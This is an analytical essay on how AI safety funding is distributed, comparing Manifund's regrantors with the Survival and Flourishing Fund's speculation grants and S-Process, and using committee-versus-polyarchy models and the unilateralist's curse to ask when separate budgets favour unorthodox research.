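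Dan Hendrycks had given $250,000 to AI Safety and Society, a publication planned by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson argued that a donor who admired the center's own work could give to it directly, and would need regranting only to use Hendrycks's judgment about other people's projects. Hendrycks thought his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, a set of questions that test AI models for dangerous knowledge, would be a fairer example. It was similar and had had time to prove itself, while the publication, by then renamed AI Frontiers, was two weeks old. His objection has held up fairly well, since Manifund now lists the $190,000 WMDP grant among its biggest successes.

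The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing too fast for an inexperienced leadership and noted that it had several other funders. Gleave defended the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

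Together these grants came to $550,000, more than a sixth of everything Manifund's regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle. Chen saw a pattern of individual, extremely busy regrantors giving large sums to established organisations. He didn't want to forbid such grants, since a large bet on one organisation is sometimes right.

Richardson and Chen's test is better suited to a program for finding small, unknown projects than to one for approving projects. Gleave's reply seems persuasive because an organisation that Open Philanthropy can't fund may need $100,000 more urgently than a promising student does, even if it already has an office and a few other donors.

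### Part-time and professional grantmakers

Regrantors have full-time jobs elsewhere, but Manifund argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A professional with tens of millions of dollars funds the best proposals first, so the last $100,000 goes to something only just worth supporting. A newcomer can spend the same amount on the two or three best things they know about. Manifund adds that a program can hand out additional budgets faster than a foundation can hire and train staff.

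The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the professional hasn't already seen and funded the newcomer's favourites. It also implies that a regrantor's later grants will be worse, which worried Becker. He expected returns to fall faster for one regrantor than for a central fund, because an individual hears of fewer projects, and he thought this made everyone's early grants look unusually strong. He still finished his first budget more confident in regrantors, relative to central grantmakers, than when he started.

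If Becker is right, a donor should hand out many small budgets and be careful about enlarging them. Manifund partly follows this approach. It gives top-ups to regrantors whose grants it likes, and Nanda and Becker each gave away more than three times the $100,000 minimum for 2025. But small budgets are a problem for long-horizon research. Chen has estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of a researcher's salary, so an entire $50,000 budget would support one person for five to ten months. A five-year program would need new funding many times.

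Ozzie, who had worked with LTFF and watched the Future Fund's regranting, commented on the launch post that he thought he made better grants as part of a team. He suggested that regrantors might lead small teams and share a full-time researcher to gather information about applicants. Chen liked some of this for large grants, but preferred to move fast on those below about $20,000.

Manifund's published plans give a rough picture of how it has set budgets.

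| Program | Regrantors | Budget each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 launch | 14 | $50,000–$400,000 | About $2 million |
| 2025 | 10 at first | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised at announcement |
| 2026, minimum plan | 10–15 | $100,000, plus top-ups | $2 million |
| 2026, larger plan | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5 million |

Manifund went further towards small budgets in a later wish list, which named 34 people it hoped to give $50,000 each if it raised $2 million. Seven worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Less conventional choices included Michael Trazzi, who organises protests against the AI race, and Janus, a pseudonymous writer on digital minds. Manifund said that being contrarian or controversial should not rule anyone out. Only two of the 34, Oliver Habryka and Richard Ngo, were also among the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November.

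Manifund wants regrantors who work at AI labs to fund part of their own budgets, now that many of them have become rich. Regrantors who give away their own money have no donor to please, which could favour unusual choices. But self-funding also means that the regrantors with the most to give will be those the leading AI companies have paid the most.

It is not clear whether any of these plans has gone ahead. The wish list included people who had not yet agreed to take part. In its bulletin of 1 November 2026, Manifund reported $7.05 million in donations across its platform that year, but did not announce a new cohort or any money raised for one. One regrantor, Abramovitch, was already working on a larger scale as head of the Falcon Fund, which opened in April. The fund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and decides in about a week. By late September it had given $140,000 to five projects.

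## How do speculation grants work, and what do they reward?

A Manifund regrantor who makes an unpopular grant loses little, except perhaps some goodwill. SFF's Recommenders evaluate a Speculator's grants a few months later, and the value they assign to those grants affects how much she can recommend next time. Her incentive to back slow or unusual research therefore depends on how the Recommenders evaluate grants.

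### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

Each Recommender draws a curve for every applicant they might want to fund. The curve shows how much good they expect from each additional dollar, so it usually starts high and falls as the applicant runs out of good uses for the money. The simplest version is defined by three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the total beyond which more money would do no good, and how sharply the curve bends in between. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, draws similar curves for the Recommenders to express how much he wants to defer to each one.

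The software then allocates the money in steps of about $1,000. At each step, a Recommender gives to the applicant where they value the next dollar most, after accounting for what other Recommenders have already given. Recommenders watch the simulated results, argue with one another and redraw their curves until the round closes. Tallinn can still adjust the final amounts.

Suppose one of six Recommenders values the first dollar to a theory group at 1, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and the other five think the group deserves nothing. If the first Recommender's share of the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 0.4, the group gets $120,000. A committee that averaged the six curves and used the same cut-off would give the group nothing, because it would value even the first dollar at only about 0.17.

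SFF designed the system to produce this result, favouring projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, although at least two Recommenders publicly disowned it. The same round recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long known for the mathematical theory of agents. Nearly all of that came from the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track, who look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, while the six on the Main Track contributed $46,000.

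However, one person's enthusiasm affects funding only to the extent that Tallinn trusts that person. SFF had planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track, but the track's Recommenders directed $14 million. SFF also gives popular projects some help by adding a simulated Recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. Its allocations added another $3.6 million.

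More than a quarter of the money recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only by raising money elsewhere. The evaluation software boosted applicants who accepted a pledge because their grants would draw in outside donations. Matching pledges probably favour groups that already have other donors over those that most funders avoid.

### Who the Speculators are

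Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the Speculators. In February 2025 the typical budget was $400,000 and the average was around $500,000, which suggests that a few Speculators had much larger budgets. Of the roughly 40 Speculators, 18 had agreed to let SFF publish their names.

The named Speculators disagree about a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts people could ever control such a system. David "davidad" Dalrymple has worked on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Others are closer to AI ethics and policy, including the philosopher Seth Lazar, Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Nell Watson. Oliver Habryka and his co-designer Andrew Critch are also on the list.

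This group is very different from Manifund's regrantors. At least five of the 18 had worked at MIRI. A mathematician with a ten-year research plan could easily find someone on this list who understood it. The other 20 or so Speculators are anonymous, so it is hard to say whether they are similar.

Speculators and Recommenders also overlap. Soares, Solaiman, Watson, Bálint Gyevnár and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were Recommenders in 2025, making up five of the nine whose names SFF published. A Speculator predicting what the Recommenders will like is therefore partly predicting what other Speculators will like, but can't be sure which ones, because SFF changes the panel every year. According to a reply defending SFF in the comments on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, three to six of the panel's six to twelve members return.

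### From application to payment

An applicant fills in one form, which serves as both a request for a speculation grant and an application to the next main round, so seeking money faster doesn't reduce the paperwork. The applicant must be either a charity, a company, or a project that a charity is willing to host. SFF can't fund an independent researcher without a host, so, for example, Lightcone Infrastructure received the money for John Wentworth's research in 2025.

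Any Speculator can then contact the applicant and recommend a grant, though SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. A decision can come within a week, but SFF sets no time limit. Most organisations receive their money within a month of a Speculator approving the request.

Some grants are larger than a typical Speculator's whole budget. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $1.12 million in speculation grants in 2024, so either several Speculators contributed or one had a very large budget. SFF's published lists do not name the Speculators behind each grant.

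The main round is much slower. For 2026, applications closed on 22 April, and Speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count towards the round. SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. An applicant who missed the deadline could still get a speculation grant but had to wait for the next main round. If that round follows the same calendar, a project that applied in June 2026 will wait fifteen months for its recommendation.

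### The way into the main round

A speculation grant is also the normal way to get into the S-Process. Without one, an applicant needs a Recommender to add the application by hand, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes as rare.

SFF also says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure covers only applications that reached the evaluation stage, and nearly all of those got there because they had a speculation grant. It therefore doesn't show how many applicants the Speculators turned away, and can't be used as an acceptance rate for 2026 applicants.

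SFF's 2025 round had about 120 proposals, according to its staff's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post from 2026. It produced nearly 90 recommendations, so roughly three quarters of the proposals that got into the round received something. For many applicants, persuading one Speculator may have been harder than any later step.

The entry rule has changed what many speculation grants are for. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), more than half of the recommended groups with a speculation grant had received $20,000 or less. Grants this small can't do much to speed up an organisation asking for several hundred thousand dollars, so they mostly serve to qualify it for the main round.

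This rule is fairly generous to unorthodox projects, since a project needs only one supporter among 40 people to be considered. But all 40 could overlook the same kind of work. In 2024, nine of the roughly 80 recommended groups had no speculation grant listed. Eight of those nine, including university laboratories at Brown and Berkeley, received money from the Fairness Track, which supports uses of AI that help disempowered people. Of the track's $2.26 million, $1.87 million went to groups that no Speculator seems to have funded. Recommenders had presumably added these groups by hand, since they would not otherwise have been considered.

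By 2025 almost all of the track's money went to groups that had speculation grants. The Speculators may have broadened their interests, or the Recommenders may have stopped looking beyond the applications they were given. The same 40 or so Speculators also decided who was guaranteed entry to SFF's three new rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, because SFF has no specialist Speculators for those topics.

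### How settlement changes a budget

When a grantee is evaluated in the main round, the software also settles the impact future that SFF recorded for the speculation grant. SFF's rules, which it says are not binding and might change, have four steps.

1. **First-dollar value.** The software treats the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round as worth $1. On that scale, it adds up the value of the first dollars recommended for the grantee, up to the size of the speculation grant. A $50,000 grant can never be worth more than $50,000 by this measure, and will usually be worth less.
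2. **Settlement budget.** Tallinn decides how much budget to give back to all the Speculators together, or lets the S-Process decide.
3. **Settlement normaliser.** The software divides the settlement budget by the total first-dollar value of all the grants it is settling.
4. **Settlement value.** It multiplies each grant's first-dollar value by the normaliser and adds the result to the Speculator's budget.

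Written as a formula, with Y for the size of the grant, F for its first-dollar value and N for the normaliser:

new budget = old budget − Y + (N × F)

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the fictional Beta Institute. The Recommenders' curves give the grant a first-dollar value of $33,000. If the normaliser is 3, the grant settles at $99,000, and Alice's budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If she is also a Recommender, the software removes her curves before valuing her grants.

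With a normaliser of 3, a grant has to be worth more than a third of its cost in first dollars to replenish the budget. The effect compounds quickly. The table shows what happens to a Speculator who starts with $400,000 and spends the whole budget each round, if the normaliser stays at 3.

| Value of grants per dollar spent | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $400,000 | $120,000 | $36,000 |
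| 0.33 (one third) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.50 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| A quarter of the budget at 0.10, the rest at 0.50 | $400,000 | $480,000 | $576,000 |

After two rounds, the Speculator whose grants are worth half their cost can direct 25 times as much money as the one whose grants are worth a tenth of their cost. This would happen even if neither thought about settlement when choosing grants, because the money moves towards people who agree with the Recommenders.

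The last row is more encouraging for unusual research. If her other grants do well, a Speculator can spend a quarter of her budget on projects the Recommenders barely value and still end up with more than she started with. She could raise that share to about two fifths before her budget began to shrink. Each dollar she spends on an unpopular project reduces her future budget by 70 cents, so settlement discourages such grants but still allows them.

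Settlement also makes Speculators compete. If Tallinn sets the settlement budget equal to what they spent, the normaliser is one divided by the average value of their grants per dollar. A Speculator then keeps her full budget only if the Recommenders judge her grants to be at least as good as the average. Even if they like her grant to a theory group, she could still lose money because they liked the other Speculators' choices more. When Tallinn puts in more than the Speculators spent, a Speculator can keep her budget with grants somewhat below the average, and the whole program grows.

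It is uncertain how much this affects speculators' choices. They are volunteers, and a bigger budget brings them more influence but no income. SFF tells Alice she can spend some or all of her budget on things the S-Process is unlikely to value. A speculator who thinks one neglected project matters more than anything they will see next year has little reason to save their budget.

### When an early grant adds money

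SFF deducts a speculation grant from the later recommendation, so the early money normally increases a group's total only when the recommendation is smaller than the grant. But a recommendation that small usually means the Recommenders did not rate the group highly, which hurts the Speculator's budget.

In a hypothetical case, the round recommends $100,000 for a group, each of those dollars is worth 0.5 first dollars, and the normaliser is 3. SFF's formula refers to dollars "recommended" for the grantee, so money beyond the recommendation presumably adds nothing to the settlement.

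| Speculation grant | Extra money for the group | Change in the Speculator's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | +$25,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | +$50,000 |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | −$150,000 |

The Speculator does best by giving the group exactly what the Recommenders were going to give it. She can give somewhat more without shrinking her budget, because the normaliser makes up for some dollars that earn nothing. Anything beyond that reduces what she can grant later.

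Speculators have sometimes gone far past that point. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had $480,000 in speculation grants, while the round's recommendation was only $32,000. At a normaliser of 3, Speculators would have got back at most $96,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $260,000 in speculation grants against a recommendation of $53,000. Speculators gave it another $235,000 the following year, and the Recommenders again valued it at far less. At least one Speculator seems to have been willing to lose budget by disagreeing with the Recommenders, though the later grant might have come from a second Speculator who didn't know how the first had fared.

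These two organisations account for over three quarters of the $850,000 by which speculation grants exceeded recommendations in 2024. The excess was about 18% of the early money given to recommended groups, twice the 2025 share. It isn't a good measure of unorthodox funding, because a large part of it in 2025 went to the Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project, which are hardly outsiders. They had received generous early grants, and the Recommenders later recommended smaller amounts.

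The calculation also assumes that an early grant doesn't change the recommendation, which is doubtful. A group that gets $50,000 in February can hire someone, produce a first result and make a stronger case by summer. An early grant much smaller than the eventual recommendation could also save a project if the researcher has three months of savings and would otherwise take another job before the round finishes. Under the entry rule, an early grant can also get a project into the round. AGI Inherent Non-Safety had a $10,000 speculation grant in 2024 and a recommendation of $135,000. If no other Speculator or Recommender would have let it in, all of the money depended on the first $10,000.

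SFF's totals show only what a group received, so they don't measure any of these effects. To measure them, someone would have to follow the applicants that the Speculators rejected.

### Settlement and slow research

An "impact future" is settled at the next main round, usually less than a year after the grant. A mathematician who receives money in April will have very little to show by September, so the Recommenders can judge her plan and her past work but have to guess at the impact. The Speculator's reward therefore depends partly on that guess, although the name suggests that it depends on the impact the grant turns out to have had.

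This isn't necessarily bad for long-horizon research. If settlement waited for results, a Speculator who supported a ten-year program would have her budget tied up for ten years. Under SFF's rules, she can get it back within months if at least one influential Recommender believes in the program. Some Recommenders do believe in such programs. In 2025, the Agent Foundations Field Network received a $20,000 speculation grant for technical research and then a recommendation of $165,000, so whoever supported it early probably gained by doing so.

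The system mainly disadvantages research the Recommenders don't believe in, whether it is slow or fast. Each grant is settled only once, and SFF's rules do not include a second valuation if the research later succeeds. Someone who funds research the Recommenders already like will keep their budget even if the research fails. Someone who backs an unpopular agenda in 2025 and turns out to be right in 2030 will have lost most of that budget years earlier.

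Long programs also need someone to promise continued funding. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that a foundation can make pledges, follow a grantee for years and offer it money to change its plans, whereas Recommenders serve for a single round and may have no influence in the next. SFF's defender answers that the 30 to 40 Speculators are a lasting group that carries knowledge from year to year. But a Speculator can't promise a third year of funding either, because her budget depends on the next settlement and none of SFF's plans are binding.

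Another commenter on the post adds that a foundation can decide a project ought to exist and then look for people to carry it out, as the Rockefeller Foundation did when it helped create molecular biology. Speculators could do some of this, but someone who tried it in reproductive genetics found that each grant took at least days, and more often weeks or months, which is a lot of work to risk without a firm budget. The discussion also covered the size of the budgets, which are small for a field where a single grant can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

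### The strain of the 2026 round

The Recommenders' judgment determines both the main grants and the Speculators' budgets, so it matters how carefully they can read proposals. In 2026 they had much less time for each one than before. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the round had over 200 applications, even after the Speculators had filtered out those nobody endorsed. SFF asked each Recommender for 30 hours of work. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and he already knew many of the applicants. He still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because nobody could keep so many applications in their head.

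He viewed SFF positively overall. The AI tools were better than in earlier years, there was more money, and he would have been happy to see his choices receive far more than the round had available.

Mowshowitz was partly responding to another Recommender, whom he calls Zack and who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*. He considered Zack's specific criticisms valid. Zack complained that SFF had asked Recommenders to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score their interest in each, which allows about 20 seconds apiece. He thought he had not read a single application in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and many had never made grants and had little training.

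Some Recommenders also drew curves that didn't match their opinions. One Recommender's first set implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the Recommender changed the curves after Zack objected. A commenter who may have been that Recommender said the limit made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Errors like these affect Speculators too, since the software uses the same kind of curve to value their grants.

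Zack also thought that Recommenders gave too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money and whether another large funder would have paid for the work anyway. If he is right, a Speculator gets little credit at settlement for saving a project that no one else would support, even though that is when her grant makes the most difference.

He still judged the funding decisions moderately good, and guessed that they achieved over half of what a better system could have with the same budget. The head of SFC, the company that runs SFF, replied that Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. He said the worst software bug had affected three proposals, and that SFC had fixed it within a day of hearing about it. He agreed that the software often fell short and planned to interview Recommenders about improvements. He warned that a shorter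 application form would attract more careless proposals.

A Recommender who spends 30 hours on only 50 proposals has 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings. That is probably enough to judge a familiar kind of project, but unfamiliar research takes longer to understand. A Speculator who has spent several days on such research may lose much of her budget because a Recommender had only half an hour to evaluate it. Lightcone Commons, whose first round also used the S-Process, does not require evaluators to look at every application, so Mowshowitz planned to skip anything outside his main interests in that round.

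The rush also affects the Speculators. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. The head of SFC cited this as evidence that speculation grants get money out faster, and they do. But a Speculator has to approve a grant by early May to get the applicant into that year's round, so Speculators may now read many of the applications in a few weeks instead of throughout the year, as intended.

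## When should separate budgets fund more unusual work than a committee?

Manifund argues that regrantors who can act alone will make more speculative grants and avoid the problems of review by committee. This is clearly right under some assumptions, but under others separate budgets make no difference, or give unusual work less money than a single funder with some interest in it would.

### One approval or a majority

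The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Which mistake an organisation makes more often depends on how it combines its members' judgments. In a polyarchy, their term for a decentralised organisation, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also analysed committees, in which all n members evaluate a project and at least k of them must approve. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the project goes ahead is

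P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

Regranting is roughly the case where one approval is enough (k = 1). Suppose ten people look at a proposal on the mathematical theory of agents, and each would independently approve it with probability 0.1. All ten refuse with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one approves about 65% of the time. A majority of six or more approves with probability 0.015%, about once in 6,800 such proposals.

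Few AI safety funders put proposals to a vote of ten, so the contrast is usually less extreme. Under Coefficient Giving's current rule, an investigator and one other person must both support a proposal. If each had an independent 10% chance of supporting it, it would pass 1% of the time.

The 65% chance also depends on all ten regrantors seeing the proposal. If each hears about only one project in five, the chance that a given regrantor funds this one falls to 2%, and the chance that anyone does falls to 18%. An applicant with few contacts may therefore gain little from ten separate budgets, unless the regrantors read open applications.

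The time it takes to read proposals is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. In the example, a ten-person committee needs ten readings for every proposal. A polyarchy that passes each proposal along until someone approves it needs 6.5 on average. A hierarchy stops at the first refusal and needs only 1.1. So the system that requires the least reading is also the least likely to fund unusual proposals, which might explain some of the conservatism that applicants attribute to funders' taste.

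### When the judges think alike

If all ten people always reach the same verdict, the proposal has a 10% chance of being funded under either rule, so it makes no difference who holds the budgets. Real judges' opinions are partly correlated, meaning that one person's verdict helps to predict another's but doesn't determine it.

In a simple model, all ten share one verdict on some fraction of proposals, perhaps because they asked the same expert, and judge the rest independently.

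| Proposals on which all ten share a verdict | At least one approves | Six or more approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.015% |
| A quarter | 51% | 2.5% |
| Half | 38% | 5% |
| Three quarters | 24% | 7.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Correlated judgments reduce the proposal's chances with separate regrantors but improve them with a committee. If each committee member probably dislikes the proposal and judges it independently, a majority will almost never support it. A majority can easily form, however, if one respected person likes the proposal and the others follow. An unorthodox agenda with an influential champion may therefore do reasonably well with a committee. Separate budgets most help agendas whose few supporters are scattered and have little influence on others.

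Adding people helps only if they bring different opinions. Forty regrantors in four circles whose members always agree are equivalent to four judges, and the chance that at least one approves a proposal is 34%. With ten independent regrantors, the chance is almost twice as high. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* compares this to antivirus software. Two programs that catch the same 90% of viruses are no better than one, but two with unrelated weaknesses would catch 99%.

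No one has published an estimate of how correlated regrantors' opinions are. Manifund's regrantors influence one another, so the top row of the table is surely too optimistic for them.

The model also treats a regrantor's judgments of different proposals as independent, which is misleading for proposals from the same agenda. A regrantor who thinks agent theory is a dead end will probably still think so next month. An agenda's chances therefore depend largely on who is chosen as a regrantor. If one in ten qualified people would support the agenda, a randomly chosen group of ten has a 35% chance of containing no supporters, and then every proposal from that agenda fails.

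A single organisation usually picks all the regrantors. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how firms and states appoint managers in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*. They found that the quality of appointees varies more over time when appointments are centralised, partly because one very capable chooser has a large effect on everyone appointed. The same probably applies to regrantors. Perceptive staff could choose people with very different views, but staff with narrow tastes could appoint forty people who nearly all think alike.

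Separate budgets help long-horizon research more when the regrantors stay the same. Suppose a program needs money in each of five years, and the donor picks ten new regrantors every year. If the chance that at least one of them approves is 65% each year, the chance of approval in all five years is 0.65^5, or about 12%. A single funder who has a 10% chance of liking the program, and then sticks to that decision, gives it nearly the same chance. If the original regrantors keep both their opinions and their budgets, the chance stays at 65%. Changing regrantors frequently could therefore remove most of the advantage of separate budgets for long-horizon research, even though it gives new heterodox ideas more chances to find a supporter.

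### How much money the agenda gets

All of these probabilities concern whether a project gets any money. An agenda's share of the total is the average of the shares that individuals give it, weighted by their budgets:

agenda's share = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

w is a regrantor's share of all the money, and s is the share of their budget that they spend on the agenda. If two of ten equal regrantors each give the agenda half their budgets, it gets 10% of the money. A majority vote among the same ten people might give it nothing. A central funder that sets aside 15% for the agenda gives it more than either arrangement.

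Unequal budgets, like those of Manifund's first regrantors, can change the result a lot. If the two supporters had $50,000 each and the other eight had $400,000 each, the agenda's share would be 1.5%.

Splitting a budget also doesn't create new supporters for an agenda. Say that each potential regrantor has a 10% chance of being a supporter, and that supporters spend half their money on the agenda. Its expected share of the total is 5% whether the money goes to ten independent regrantors, ten who all think alike, or one person. But the single person gives the agenda half of the total 10% of the time and otherwise nothing, while ten independent regrantors give it something 65% of the time, most often 5% or 10% of the total. A few theorists who need to pay their rent would probably prefer the ten independent regrantors, but a group that wants to open an institute might do better with the single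 funder.

So separate budgets raise an agenda's expected share mainly when the alternative is a rule that discards minority opinions. Some group processes, such as SFF's S-Process, don't discard them. One enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to get a project funded there, so the S-Process works more like a set of budgets than like a vote. Comparing Manifund with SFF's main round is therefore a poor test of whether individual budgets do better than committees.

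Large funders can also deliberately set aside money for minority opinions. *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes how Open Philanthropy did this. Besides the 10% that program officers could give at their own discretion, up to a further 40% could go to grants that senior staff might not be persuaded of, as long as senior staff could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. A program officer who believed in an unpopular agenda could have given it a larger share than the two regrantors in the example did.

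The size of the funder also matters. A 10% share of what Manifund's regrantors gave away in 2025 would have been about $200,000. Coefficient Giving could match that with 0.02% of its expected AI safety spending for 2026. So a donor who wants to help agent theory might achieve more by changing one program officer's mind than by funding a group of regrantors.

Set-asides still require someone to choose which unusual projects to fund. If several people must agree on each one, unpopular agendas face the same obstacle inside the 15% as outside it. Discretionary money avoids this obstacle because one person decides how to spend it, which makes it a small regranting budget inside a foundation.

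### The bad projects that also get through

Sah and Stiglitz distinguish between good and bad projects, which judges approve with different probabilities. Suppose ten judges receive 1,000 unorthodox proposals, of which 100 are good. Each judge approves a good proposal with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.02. The table gives the expected numbers of good and bad proposals the group funds.

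| Approvals needed | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 165 |
| 2 | 26 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

If one approval is enough, the group funds most of the good projects, but also more than two bad projects for every good one it funds. Requiring a second approval removes 90% of the bad projects and 60% of the good ones.

The best rule depends on the stakes, which Sah and Stiglitz summarise as β, the total loss from funding every bad project divided by the total gain from funding every good one. In this example, one approval is better than two if β is below about 2.3. If a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, β is 9 and the group should ask for two approvals. If a good project gains ten times what a bad one loses, β is 0.9 and one approval is enough.

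They also prove, more generally, that the best rule requires less than a majority if β is below 1 and each judge is more likely to refuse a good project than to accept a bad one. Heterodox research easily meets the second condition, since most judges refuse nearly all of it. The condition on β is harder to establish. Manifund describes its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Anyone who believes that about alignment research should accept a low bar for approval, but someone who thinks most neglected agendas are neglected for good reasons should want at least a second opinion.

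A larger group should also require more approvals, though the number should grow more slowly than the group. With the same judges as before, but with a third of the proposals good and gains and losses equal, the best rule is to require one approval from a group of ten and three from a group of forty. If only one approval is required, a bad project gets funded 55% of the time with forty judges, compared with 18% with ten. SFF therefore probably made it easier for weak projects to get an early grant when it doubled its number of Speculators, although those projects still have to pass the S-Process to receive more.

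### The unilateralist's curse

Some bad projects only waste their grants, but others do harm. If each of ten regrantors independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the project has a 65% chance of finding a funder. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people each want to take an action only if it would be good for everyone, but each estimates its value with a random error. No one is selfish or biased, but the action goes ahead if even the most optimistic person thinks it is good. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, one person acting alone will go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

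One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They could share their information, take a majority vote or each set a higher bar. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. These remedies would defeat much of the purpose of giving regrantors separate budgets, because a regrantor who funds only what she expects most of her colleagues to approve will make roughly the same choices as a committee.

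Giving many people a veto has the opposite problem. If ten people could each block a good project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 65% of the time. Manifund avoids this by giving the veto to its staff rather than to every regrantor. This suits unorthodox work as long as staff veto projects that could do harm and let through those that merely look unpromising.

In the comments on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, Stefan Schubert raised the curse as an objection to spreading out funding. Michael Plant replied that the harmful projects funded this way must be weighed against the good ones a central funder misses, and that it isn't obvious which loss is larger. Ivy Mazzola thought a central funder's refusal protects less than it seems to, because people with a risky AI project can often find a rich backer elsewhere.

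Bostrom and colleagues concede that progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that a rule of conformity might well have made the past worse. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. It lists pressures that already discourage people from acting alone, such as loyalty to friends and the loss of funding and promotion, and concludes that another reason to conform would hold back progress in most fields. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated part of this argument, suggesting that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that modern science, which gives prizes for originality, may no longer have much bias against independent action.

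A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the curse requires people to share an idea of the common good. If they want different things, they have no agreed best outcome to overshoot. Donors and regrantors in AI safety share more aims than most groups, so they can't easily dismiss the curse for that reason.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often handles the problem well. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it to the next stage of testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, it is good that entrepreneurs try, even though most will fail. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three.

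Armstrong's argument applies differently to regranting projects that people might all call "speculative". A $20,000 grant to a mathematician who studies idealised agents is similar to the early drug candidate. The likely worst result is a few wasted months, and she will need other funders' approval before the work can grow. A grant to collect dangerous capabilities data, or to publish a method that makes AI models more capable, could do damage before anyone else has looked at it. The curse is therefore a good reason to have several people check grants that could do such damage, but a weak reason to refuse the mathematician's. Some theory might eventually help developers build more powerful systems, but a committee would have trouble judging that risk too.

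### Seeing every application

A central evaluator can compare each project with all the others. With 100 proposals and enough money for ten, an evaluator who ranks them all correctly will fund the best ten. If the proposals are instead divided at random among ten regrantors with equally good judgment, and each funds the best of its ten, they will fund on average only 6.7 of the top ten. This is because some regrantors receive two or more of the top ten but can fund only one, while others receive none and fund a weaker proposal.

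Regrantors can reduce this loss by sharing proposals and leaving money unspent when they see nothing good. But sharing proposals also tends to make their opinions more alike, so they can't get the full benefit of both comparing proposals and judging them independently.

The central evaluator has this advantage only if they understand each project as well as a regrantor would, and they may not. Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes*, written from inside a large foundation, reports that the final decision-maker usually knows much less about a project than the program officer who investigated it, who in turn knows much less than the applicant. A program officer who has to win over the decision-maker looks for projects that will appeal to that person. A regrantor who has worked in a small field for years both investigates and decides, which removes the gap in knowledge between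 program officer and decision-maker.

Comparing proposals also corrects only some errors. Reading all 100 helps if the evaluator's mistakes are random, but an evaluator who wrongly believes that a whole branch of mathematics is useless will rank every proposal from that branch near the bottom, however carefully they compare proposals. Ten regrantors with different prejudices would make worse choices among ordinary projects but might fund a few projects from that branch.

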